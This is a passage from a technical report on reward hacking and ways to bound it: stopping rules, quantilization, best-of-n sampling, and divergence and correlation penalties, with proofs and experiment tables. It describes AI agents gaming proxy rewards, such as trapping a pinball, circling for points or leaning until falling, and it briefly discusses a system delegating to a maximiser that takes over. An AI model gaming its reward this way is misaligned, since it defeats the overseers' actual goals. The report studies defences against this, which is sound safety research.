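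Training roughly follows the steepest path up the proxy. Inside the solid, this path is a straight line in the proxy's direction, so the true reward also rises if the proxy is less than 90° from it. When the path reaches a face, it turns to follow that face, because probabilities can't go below zero. Moving in the new direction may lower the true reward. The path turns again at each further face, and each turn may have the same effect.

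A different proxy for the three answers correctly scores the trick answer 0, but scores ordinary answers 1 and good ones 0.8. Its angle to the true reward is 41°. Starting from a policy that gives each answer a third of the time, the steepest path up the proxy first removes the trick answers. By the time they are gone, 44% of answers are good and the true reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.72. After that, the proxy can rise only by replacing good answers with ordinary ones, and the true reward falls back to 0.5 once every answer is ordinary.

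The stopping rule needs only an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A training step lowers the true reward only if it points more than 90° away from it. The angle between the step and the true reward is at most the angle between the step and the proxy plus $\theta$. So a step is safe if it points within $90° - \theta$ of the proxy, and a developer can check this without knowing the true reward. In symbols, a step from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$ is safe if

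$$\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\hat R}(\pi_i)}{\text{distance moved}} \ge \sin\theta \cdot \lVert\hat R\rVert,$$

where the distance is between the two occupancy measures and $\lVert\hat R\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's arrow after projection onto the space that contains the solid. Training should stop when the proxy gain per unit of movement drops below the right-hand side. If that gain only ever decreases, as it does on the steepest path, Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward.

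In the example, the slide along the edge points 79° away from the proxy. With $\theta$ at 41°, the rule allows steps only up to 49° from the proxy, so training stops with a true reward of 0.72. A developer who wrongly believed that $\theta$ was at most 10° would have allowed steps up to 80° and ended at 0.5. The rule guarantees nothing if the assumed maximum for $\theta$ is too low. For the original proxy, $\theta$ is 106°, and no step in any direction is safe.

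Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They generated a true reward and a series of proxies at increasing distances from it, for a total of 30,400 runs. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs. With the rule it never fell, but stopping early lost reward, with average losses ranging from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in grids with a cliff. The loss varied widely between runs, and in at least half of those in random environments it was about 0.1% or less.

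The losses occur because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would fall, even though most of the others would still rise. That caution may be justified where a decline would do serious harm. However, these tests favoured the rule, because the experimenters had created both rewards and could calculate the angle between them. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the method and data that produced the proxy, or from expensive expert judgements of the true reward.

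The first of these can fail badly when the proxy comes from observing people's behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that if the learning method assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, an angle of 60°. As the detour example shows, the method can't distinguish rewards that differ by a shaping that cancels under its assumed discount factor. When that factor is wrong, the shaping no longer cancels and can be large enough to dominate the rest of the reward. Their result concerns the worst case over all reward functions, so prior knowledge about the true reward could rule out some of these failures.

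### Why real proxies fail the condition

Everitt and colleagues rejected uniform closeness because cases like the boat in the lagoon violate it. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same objection to work on robust reinforcement learning that caps the error at a constant. They find that in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy is wrong "by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states". In their traffic simulation, for example, the true penalty for a blocked on-ramp grows with every minute drivers wait. Any cap high enough to cover such a state would make the $2e$ bound useless.

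Ordinary testing can't establish the cap either, because $e$ is the maximum error over everything the policy could do, and an audit of the base policy's answers will usually miss an error as rare as the trick. Laidlaw and colleagues instead require a correlation, which allows unlimited errors on anything the base policy never does.

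## What does quantilization guarantee?

A *q-quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's actions, ranked by proxy reward. It guarantees that the average harm of any kind is at most 1/q times what it is under the base policy. Quantilization limits how far the policy can move from the base policy, so the guarantee requires no cap on how badly the proxy misjudges any individual action.

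Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. MIRI's *New paper*, which summarises her results, presents it as a precise version of "satisficing", settling for an option that is good enough. An ordinary satisficer may settle for something bizarre, whereas a quantilizer will rarely do so if the base policy does so rarely enough.

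### The proof

A quantilizer ranks actions from the highest proxy reward to the lowest and keeps the top actions until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would push the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q is kept. The quantilizer then divides the kept probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. With q = 1, the result is the base policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes the policy that always takes the highest-scoring action the base policy could take.

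Write $Q(a)$ for the quantilizer's probability of taking action $a$, and let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative. By construction, $Q(a) \le \pi_{\text{base}}(a)/q$ for every action. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \sum_a \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

The guarantee holds even if $c$ is unknown. It could be the damage an action does in dollars, or 1 for actions that crash a market and 0 for all others. For a biased training signal, the useful choice of $c$ is the amount by which the proxy overrates the action. If this overestimate averages $k$ under the base policy, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus $k/q$.

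In the three-answer example, the proxy overrates only the trick answer, by 1.2, so $k$ is 0.0012.

| q | Trick answers | Good answers | Ordinary answers | True reward | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% | 0.549 | 0.0012 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0.99 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.2 |

The average overestimate grows by exactly 10, 100 and 1,000 times, so the bound can't be tighter. At q = 0.1 the quantilizer has nearly the best possible true reward, and at q = 0.001 it is the proxy-maximising policy.

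Overseers who know $k$ can find the best q without knowing which answer is overrated. They compute the expected proxy reward minus $k/q$ for each q and take the maximum, which here is 0.99 at q = 0.1. If they knew only that $k$ is at most 0.06, the same calculation would guarantee only 0.40 at q = 0.1 and 0.49 at q = 1, which is the base policy, so they should stay with the base policy.

Unlike the largest error, $k$ is an average over the base policy's behaviour, so an audit can bound it. Suppose an auditor checks 100 of the base policy's answers and finds none overrated. The auditor can then be 95% confident that at most about 3% of answers are overrated. True rewards can't be negative and no proxy reward exceeds 1.2, so no answer is overrated by more than 1.2, and $k$ is at most about 0.035. The 0.1-quantilizer's guaranteed true reward is then about 0.65, well short of 0.99 but above the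 base policy's 0.549. This guarantee holds even though the audit probably missed the trick answer.

### Why no other policy does better

Taylor's second theorem is that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward of all policies that meet the same condition, that no non-negative cost grows more than 1/q-fold in expectation.

If a cost is 1 for some action $a^*$ and 0 for every other action, its expected value is the probability of $a^*$. A policy that meets the condition therefore can't make $a^*$ more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, and the same cap applies to every other action. The quantilizer gets the most proxy reward possible under these caps by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next-highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

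A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this theorem is the important part of the work, since many other methods also keep a policy near a trusted one. The theorem applies where it's easy to name a safe base policy but hard to say anything about the harm except that it is never negative. Another commenter suggests skipping the top answers and sampling from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. In the example, that would avoid the trick answer, but half the answers would be ordinary and the true reward would be 0.75 instead of 0.99. It also wouldn't improve the guarantee, since an unknown error could equally affect the answers in that band.

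The theorem also shows a weakness in a common alternative, which is to maximise the sum of the proxy reward and a bonus for resembling human demonstrations. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that such a method may still settle on a single action. If there are very many possible actions, that action's base probability is close to zero, so the harm it could do is practically unlimited.

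### Choosing the best of n answers

*Best-of-n sampling*, a method developers already use, gives a similar guarantee. It draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return a given answer only if that answer appears among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times the answer's base probability. The expected value of any non-negative cost is therefore at most n times its value under the base policy, so n corresponds to 1/q in the quantilizer's bound.

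*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given answer when no two answers have the same score. If a single draw from the base policy scores no higher than answer $y$ with probability $F$, and strictly lower with probability $F^-$, best-of-n returns $y$ with probability $F^n - (F^-)^n$. Since $F - F^-$ is the base probability of $y$, factoring this expression shows again that best-of-n makes $y$ at most n times as likely as the base policy does. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds a family of measures of how far best-of-n moves from the base policy. The strictest, the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, is at most log n.

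| n | Trick answers | Good answers | Ordinary answers | True reward | Growth in average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 64.1% | 34.9% | 0.816 | 9.96-fold |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.905 | 95-fold |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 0.368 | 632-fold |

Best-of-10 does worse than the 0.1-quantilizer because all ten draws are ordinary in 35% of cases. Best-of-1,000 does better than the 0.001-quantilizer because 37% of the time none of its draws is a trick. The chance that best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes. In the example, true reward peaks at 0.954 with 38 draws and declines with more.

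Real reward models show the same rise and fall. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. As n grew, accuracy first rose above the base model's and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high. The paper also proves that for some problems the regret does grow with the square root of n, and warns that it may be impossible to know in advance where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into physical actions, and reports that a larger n increasingly favours candidates with over-optimistic scores. It tests a softer rule that spreads probability over several high-scoring candidates. Any such rule keeps the cap of n, because it still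 chooses among n draws.

Drawing many answers, estimating the score that marks the top 10%, and then drawing again until an answer exceeds that score imitates the quantilizer more closely. This method was also suggested under *explained simply quantilizers*. In the example, it removes the ordinary answers that best-of-10 lets through.

### When the proxy also misses benefits

So far, the unknown part of the reward could only reduce the true reward. Carey also allows it to increase the true reward. He writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus an unmodelled part $I$, and assumes that $I$ averages at least $-k$ over the base policy's actions. This assumption reflects the idea that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but then has to demonstrate it properly. The policy with the best guarantee depends on how large $I$ can be in either direction.

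Suppose $I$ is never more than some number $c$. Then $c - I$ is never negative, so it counts as a cost, and the quantilizer's guarantee gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{true reward}] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{proxy reward}] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

If $c = 0$, this is Taylor's result. Otherwise the last term can be large. In the example, allowing ordinary answers to be worth just 0.01 more than their proxy reward lowers the guarantee at q = 0.1 from 0.99 to 0.90. The extra value on 90% of answers can offset a lot of harm in the other 10%, so the base policy's average still looks fine, but the quantilizer discards the 90% and samples only from the 10% that contains the harm.

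The guarantees are different if unmodelled benefits have no limit but the proxy never overrates an action by more than $c$. Maximising the proxy then guarantees the highest proxy reward minus $c$, and imitating the base policy guarantees its average proxy reward minus $k$. Carey's proof shows that no policy can guarantee more than the larger of these two. If the overseers in the example knew that no answer was overrated by more than 0.3, maximising the proxy would guarantee 0.9, the 0.1-quantilizer 0.702 and imitation 0.549. If the limit were 1.2, maximising would guarantee 0 and imitation would be best.

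If $I$ has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the base policy has a guarantee. Any other policy must take some action more often than the base policy and another less often. If the first action carries an enormous harm and the second an enormous benefit, in proportions that cancel under the base policy, the new policy's expected loss can be arbitrarily large. One weakness MIRI lists is that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. For example, a person's everyday choices may have large distant consequences, good and bad, that roughly cancel on average. Selecting among those choices by a proxy that ignores such consequences could upset the balance.

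The guarantee therefore suits tasks where the proxy measures every important benefit and the worry is about side effects. Taylor's example of making money on the stock market without causing a crash is plausibly such a task.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. He ranked human demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction. For comparison, he trained one network to imitate all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent to maximise the proxy.

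| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | What the proxy maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with full imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (901 demonstrations) | Position to the right | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot (3,835) | Average forward lean | Staying upright and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, similar at larger q |
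| Video Pinball (380) | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the proxy maximiser in all three tasks, but beat plain imitation in only one. The pattern doesn't match the theory. Quantilizers did worse than imitation in Pinball, the only task where the unmodelled part has an upper limit, since it is purely a penalty, and they did best in Hopper, where they had no guarantee. In the human demonstrations for Hopper, though, forward lean went along with good performance, so selecting for it also selected better examples to copy.

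Carey gives two reasons why practice can fall short of theory. The quantilizer has only a sample from the base policy, and the network only approximates the distribution it should copy. Sample size may explain some of the difference between tasks, since the top 1% of the Hopper demonstrations is 38 examples, while the top 1% of the pinball games is about four.

### Corrupt states

Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to their decision process with corrupt rewards. Their quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those whose proxy reward is at least a threshold δ, goes there and stays.

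The proof relies on the easy environment described earlier, in which the agent can reach and stay in any state and high rewards are common. Let $f$ be the share of states that are corrupt. At least a share 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold, so the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most $f/(1-\delta)$. In the worst case, that state is worth nothing. Any other state it picks is worth at least δ, so its average true reward per step is at least

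$$\delta\left(1-\frac{f}{1-\delta}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta = 1-\sqrt f$, which gives a regret per step of at most $1-(1-\sqrt f)^2$. This bound is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, but it weakens quickly, to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are. In the earlier environment with a thousand states and two swapped rewards, the bound is 0.09, compared with the proxy maximiser's regret of 0.999.

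Randomising helps because optimisation tends to lead an agent to the states with exploitable errors. If the corrupt states were scattered at random, as Everitt and colleagues note, randomising would achieve nothing. What the agent randomises over also matters. In one of their examples, a single action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher proxy reward. An agent that randomises over actions, even with a preference for high scores, ends up in the corrupt state nearly all the time. The quantilising agent randomises over the two states instead, so it picks the good one half the time.

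Their experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, one to four goal tiles had a reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. With four goal tiles, a standard reinforcement learning agent (Q-learning) earned an average true reward of about 0.01 after a million steps, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent with a threshold of δ = 0.8 earned 0.77, close to the 0.72 expected from choosing evenly among the five high-scoring tiles. With one goal tile it earned only 0.05, whereas choosing evenly between the two high-scoring tiles would give 0.45. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised its reward to 0.38. The theorem doesn't cover these grids, because most of their tiles have a reward of only 0.1.

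The results also varied widely between runs. With four goals, the standard deviation was 0.32, about what we would expect if one run in five settled permanently on the corrupt tile. Like the other guarantees for quantilizers, the theorem limits the average loss but does not rule out an occasional total loss.

Most environments don't let an agent earn reward by standing still. For these, Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that chooses among policies that draw their reward from separate sets of states. Its bound is often weak, because the agent spends much of its time travelling under such policies, and it is impractical to build. They speculate that the boat race would be a favourable case. Circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent that accepted the lower score could choose at random among many winning strategies.

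### Many decisions in a row

The factor 1/q applies to one choice. If an agent makes $T$ choices and quantilizes each separately, a particular sequence of choices can become $(1/q)^T$ times as likely.

Suppose a trading agent makes 20 decisions. The base policy trades aggressively one time in ten, independently each time, and the market crashes only if all 20 trades are aggressive. The base policy has a one in $10^{20}$ chance of causing a crash. If the proxy favours aggressive trades, a 0.1-quantilizer makes one at every step, so the crash is certain even though no single decision became more than ten times as likely.

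One remedy is to treat the whole sequence as a single action and pick from the top 10% of sequences. The probability of the crash is then at most one in $10^{19}$. But the agent also gains much less from the proxy, because a typical sequence in the top 10% contains only four or five aggressive trades. Similarly, a language model can be quantilized on each word or on the finished answer, and best-of-n sampling on complete answers does the latter.

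The compounding disappears if the harm from separate decisions adds up. Each decision's expected harm then grows at most 1/q-fold, and so does the total. An extension called quantilal control uses a version of this assumption for Markov decision processes. It assumes that the unknown penalty is a sum over the states the agent visits, and that a limit on the base policy's expected penalty is known. In the worst case, the entire penalty falls on the state with the largest ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's. The best policy therefore maximises expected proxy reward minus a constant times that ratio. If the rules of the environment are known, a computer can find this policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. With ordinary discounting, the policy needs to depend only on the current state.

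Whether the assumption holds depends on what counts as a state. If the state is only the current price, the crash isn't a penalty for any single state, and quantilal control may miss it. If the state also records how many aggressive trades the agent has made, "20 out of 20" is itself a state, and the method limits how often the agent visits it. But a state description that records everything relevant about the past can be enormous, and writing one requires knowing what is relevant.

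### A safe base policy and a few bits of choice

Every version of the guarantee limits harm to a multiple of the harm the base policy causes. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million uses, a 0.001-quantilizer may cause one as often as once in a thousand. MIRI says the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution.

The usual proposal for the base policy is an imitation of people, or a language model that has not yet had reinforcement learning. The guarantee then depends on the model's behavior, so if people take a dangerous action once in a million cases and the model takes it once in a thousand, the bound is a multiple of one in a thousand. One commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* worries about this because language models learn from a great deal of fiction, which can distort their predictions of what people would do. Another asks whether a system could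 flood the list of options with trivial variations of one dangerous action. In a quantilizer, the variations together have only as much weight as the base policy gives them, so flooding the list would work only if each option counted equally.

The same reasoning answers an old objection to satisficing, that building a maximiser and letting it take over is a very effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI replies that delegating to a maximiser is just another action for a quantilizer, so the quantilizer will hardly ever do it if the base policy hardly ever does.

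A more sceptical view is that a quantilizer is only an optimiser with a short output. If we draw a long list of actions at random from the base policy, one of the first 1/q or so will probably be in the top fraction q, and specifying its place in the list takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. An optimiser limited to that many bits of output therefore does roughly as well as the quantilizer. Researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and found that approach unsatisfactory, so on this view quantilization adds little.

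The comparison is sound, but it depends on the bits selecting from a list drawn from trusted behaviour, where the rarer an action is under the base policy, the more bits it takes to single out. In an ordinary language, a short message can name something very dangerous. The base policy gives the trick answer one time in a thousand, so singling it out takes about 10 bits. A 0.1-quantilizer has only 3.3 bits and gives the trick answer 1% of the time. The same restriction applies to excellent actions. If only one in a billion of the base policy's answers solved a problem, finding one reliably would take about 30 bits, and a quantilizer with that many bits could make a disaster a billion times as likely.

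## If the signal is right on average, how far may the policy move?

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single answer can become. If the proxy is accurate on average over the base policy's answers, limiting an average of these increases is enough. The proxy's error on the new policy's answers is then at most its typical error on the base policy's answers, multiplied by a factor that grows as the new policy moves away from the base policy.

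### Reweighting the errors

Let $d(a) = \hat R(a) - R(a)$ be the proxy's error on answer $a$, and let $L(a) = \pi(a)/\pi_{\text{base}}(a)$ be the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that answer. If the base policy gives every answer the new policy gives, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[d] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,d(a) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\,L(a)\,d(a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[L\,d].$$

Statisticians call this step a *change of measure*. It turns the new policy's average error into an average over the base policy's answers, with each error weighted by $L$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Writing $\varepsilon$ for the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers, we get

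$$|J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_R(\pi)| \le \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[L^2]} = \varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the *chi-squared divergence* of the new policy from the base policy. It equals the average of $L$ over the new policy's answers, minus 1, and is zero if the policies are identical. A policy that always gives one answer, which the base policy gives with probability $p$, has a divergence of $1/p - 1$, so moving to rare answers makes the divergence large.

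In the three-answer example, $\varepsilon$ is $1.2 \times \sqrt{0.001}$, or about 0.038. The proxy-maximising policy has a chi-squared divergence of 999, so the bound is 0.038 × 31.6 = 1.2, which equals its actual error. The 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of 9, and the bound is 0.12, ten times its actual average error of 0.012. The quantilizer's own guarantee was exact because it uses the average overestimate, which is much smaller than $\varepsilon$ when errors are large but rare. The chi-squared bound is tighter when errors are spread out. If the proxy overrated every answer by 0.1, the quantilizer's guarantee at q = 0.1 would limit the average overestimate to 1, while the chi-squared bound would limit it to 0.32.

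The inequality also limits how far the policy may move. If overseers can tolerate a gap of 0.1 between proxy and true reward, $1+\chi^2$ must stay below $(0.1/0.038)^2$, so the divergence $\chi^2$ may be at most about 5.9. Halving the proxy's error would quadruple the permitted $1+\chi^2$.

It also leads to a regret bound. Suppose training may choose any policy with a divergence of at most $c$. The argument for the $2e$ bound still works with $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+c}$ in place of $e$, so the true reward of the permitted policy with the highest proxy reward is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{1+c}$ below that of the best permitted policy. A policy that always gives good answers has a divergence of 9.1. With $c = 9.1$, the regret bound is 0.24, compared with 2.4 from the $2e$ bound. The policy that maximises the proxy within this limit gives 98% good answers and 2% trick answers, so its actual regret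 is 0.02.

### Why no learner can do much better

The lower bound in *Pointwise or Pairwise* has the same form. The paper measures coverage by $C$, the average over prompts of one divided by the base policy's probability of the answer the new policy chooses. For a policy that gives a single answer to each prompt, $C$ is exactly $1+\chi^2$. In the paper's formula, $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error. This report uses $\varepsilon$ for the root mean squared error, so the unavoidable regret is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ in our notation.

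The learner in this theorem is less restricted than one that must rely on a fixed proxy. It receives prompts, answers from the base policy and noisy samples of the true reward, and it may output any policy. Its only limitation is that the true reward lies slightly outside its set of candidate reward functions, at a root-mean-square distance of $\varepsilon$ from the nearest one.

In an example with $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each prompt has two possible answers, and the base policy gives the second one 10% of the time. For half of the prompts, every reward function the learner considers scores both answers 0.5, but the second answer's true reward is either 0.72 or 0.28, and nothing about the prompt indicates which. These errors are large, but they affect only 5% of the data, so their root-mean-square is 0.05.

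The proof spreads the errors over so many prompts that each prompt's second answer appears too few times for the learner to estimate its value from noisy data. Two possible true rewards that differ on a single prompt then produce nearly the same data. A learner that chooses between the two answers by tossing a coin has an average regret of 0.056. No learner can guarantee less than half of that, because the data contain too little information about answers that the base policy rarely gives, and a limit on the average error permits large errors on those answers.

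The number of prompts in the construction grows with the amount of data. If that number were fixed, enough data would eventually settle every case. The result also applies only to limits on the average error. The largest error in this example is 0.22, and according to the paper, the regret is of the same order. Overseers who could cap the largest error directly would face no coverage penalty.

In the paper's upper bounds, a learner that maximises its estimated reward needs good coverage of every answer that some plausible reward function would favour. A cautious learner subtracts $\varepsilon\sqrt{C-1}$ from each policy's estimated reward, and its regret depends only on the coverage of the best policy. With the running example's proxy, always giving good answers would score about 1 − 0.11 = 0.89 after this deduction, and always giving the trick answer would score close to zero. The cautious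 learner therefore chooses good answers, even though it has no information about which answer the proxy misjudges.

### From an average error to a correlation

A root-mean-square error changes when someone rescales the proxy, just as the largest error does. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this by assuming a correlation $r$ above zero between the proxy and the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Their main theorem bounds the change in true reward from the base policy:

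$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi)-J_{\hat R}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The left side is the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations of the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. The first term on the right is the gain in proxy reward, measured the same way. The second term is a penalty for moving, which is zero if the correlation is perfect and otherwise grows with the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

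The proof applies the same Cauchy–Schwarz step to a different error. It standardises both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtracts $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy, so its average under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging this bound gives the theorem.

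A lower correlation raises the factor $1/r$, but it shrinks the bracket faster. For a given divergence, the bound is at most $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This multiplier is 0.77 at the running example's correlation of 0.968 and 0.27 at a correlation of 0.5.

For the 0.1-quantilizer, the proxy gain is 3.00 standard deviations and the penalty is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The theorem therefore guarantees a true gain of 2.32 standard deviations, or a true reward of at least 0.90. For the proxy-maximising policy, the proxy gain rises to 4.31 but the penalty rises to 7.90, so the guaranteed true reward falls slightly below zero.

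The bound is positive only if the proxy gain exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This has the same form as the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, which required the proxy gain per unit of movement to exceed the sine of an angle. Since the correlation $r$ is the cosine of an angle, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is its sine. Here, though, the angle is calculated with each answer weighted by how often the base policy gives it. This weighting reduces the angle between proxy and true reward from 106°, when all three answers counted equally, to 14°.

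The theorem may fail to certify a better policy even when one exists. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, some problem has a policy that beats the base policy on both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero. For every such correlation, there are also problems in which maximising the bound yields the best possible policy. If $r$ is known, a developer can find out which case applies by computing the bound during training.

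### Small changes that add up

When an agent makes many decisions, the divergence must compare occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that the two policies visit. The usual penalty in language-model training instead compares the probabilities of actions in each state and averages the differences. An agent's action probabilities can stay close to the base policy's in every state and still lead it to different states.

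A counterexample from Laidlaw and colleagues has two groups of states. In the first, the proxy and the true reward agree. In the second, the agent almost always starts in a state with a high true reward but a low proxy reward. At each step it may move permanently to a state with a low true reward but a high proxy reward. The base policy makes this move 1% of the time, and a second policy makes it 2% of the time. The discount factor is 0.99.

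If the correlation is 0.5, the second policy raises the discounted share of time spent in the bad state from 12.5% to 16.7%. The proxy reward rises by 0.083 and the true reward falls by the same amount. The policies differ in only one state, where their probabilities of 1% and 2% give a KL divergence of only 0.004 nats. With a discount factor of 0.999 and probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the divergence falls to 0.0004 nats, but the loss of true reward hardly changes. The occupancy penalty would rule out the second policy, because the penalty is about 0.145, which exceeds the proxy gain of 0.083.

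The theorem behind the example covers a wide family of penalties, including KL and chi-squared, with any increasing scale applied to them. For each such penalty on action probabilities and each correlation below 1, there is a problem in which some policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the true reward. Strengthening the penalty doesn't solve this, because the same failure can still occur in a problem with a longer horizon.

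The distinction disappears for a language model that receives one prompt, writes one answer and gets one score, because the answer is a single action with no later states. If each word fragment counts as a separate action, the two versions of KL divergence still match, since only one sequence of fragments produces any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two approaches to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

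### Five environments

They tested the penalty on four simulated control tasks and one language-model task. The traffic task is the one with the blocked on-ramps. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits political costs. In the glucose task, the policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy measures the cost of the insulin instead of the patients' health. The tomato task is a small grid in which a robot gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In the language-model task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

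The table shows the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
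| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did much worse than the base policy. Policies trained with the occupancy penalty beat the base policy in all five tasks. They achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The pandemic proxy leaves out one of the things that matter, and staying near the base policy can't make up for that.

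The evidence for using occupancy measures is stronger than the evidence for using chi-squared divergence. In the glucose task, a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9, close to the result for a chi-squared penalty on occupancy, while a chi-squared penalty on actions scored −74.8, worse than the base policy. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited gave the best result, −10.24. Chi-squared did clearly better in the tomato task, where a KL penalty on the same occupancy measure scored 6.86.

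These results also benefited from the experimenters choosing each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which a real developer would not have. The language-model task has the further weakness that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack the larger reward model too, which is why the experimenters left out training on it.

### The exact worst case

The theorem gives a valid lower bound but not the best one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and a given mean and standard deviation under the base policy. If $P$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the smallest possible true gain, also in standard deviations, is

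$$r\,P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}.$$

They derive this with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter explanation is to split the standardised true reward into $r$ times the standardised proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The first part gains $rP$. The remainder has standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and the part of the policy's movement that follows the proxy can't affect it. That leaves $\chi^2 - P^2$, which in the worst case runs directly against the remainder. The older theorem counts all of $\chi^2$ as movement against it.

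This raises the 0.1-quantilizer's guaranteed true reward from 0.90 to 0.98, close to the actual value of 0.99. The guarantee improves because nearly all of the movement follows the proxy: $P^2$ is 8.98 and $\chi^2$ is 9. For the proxy-maximising policy, $P^2$ is only 18.6, while $\chi^2$ is 999. The exact worst case is a loss of 3.65 standard deviations, which gives a true reward of zero, equal to the policy's actual reward.

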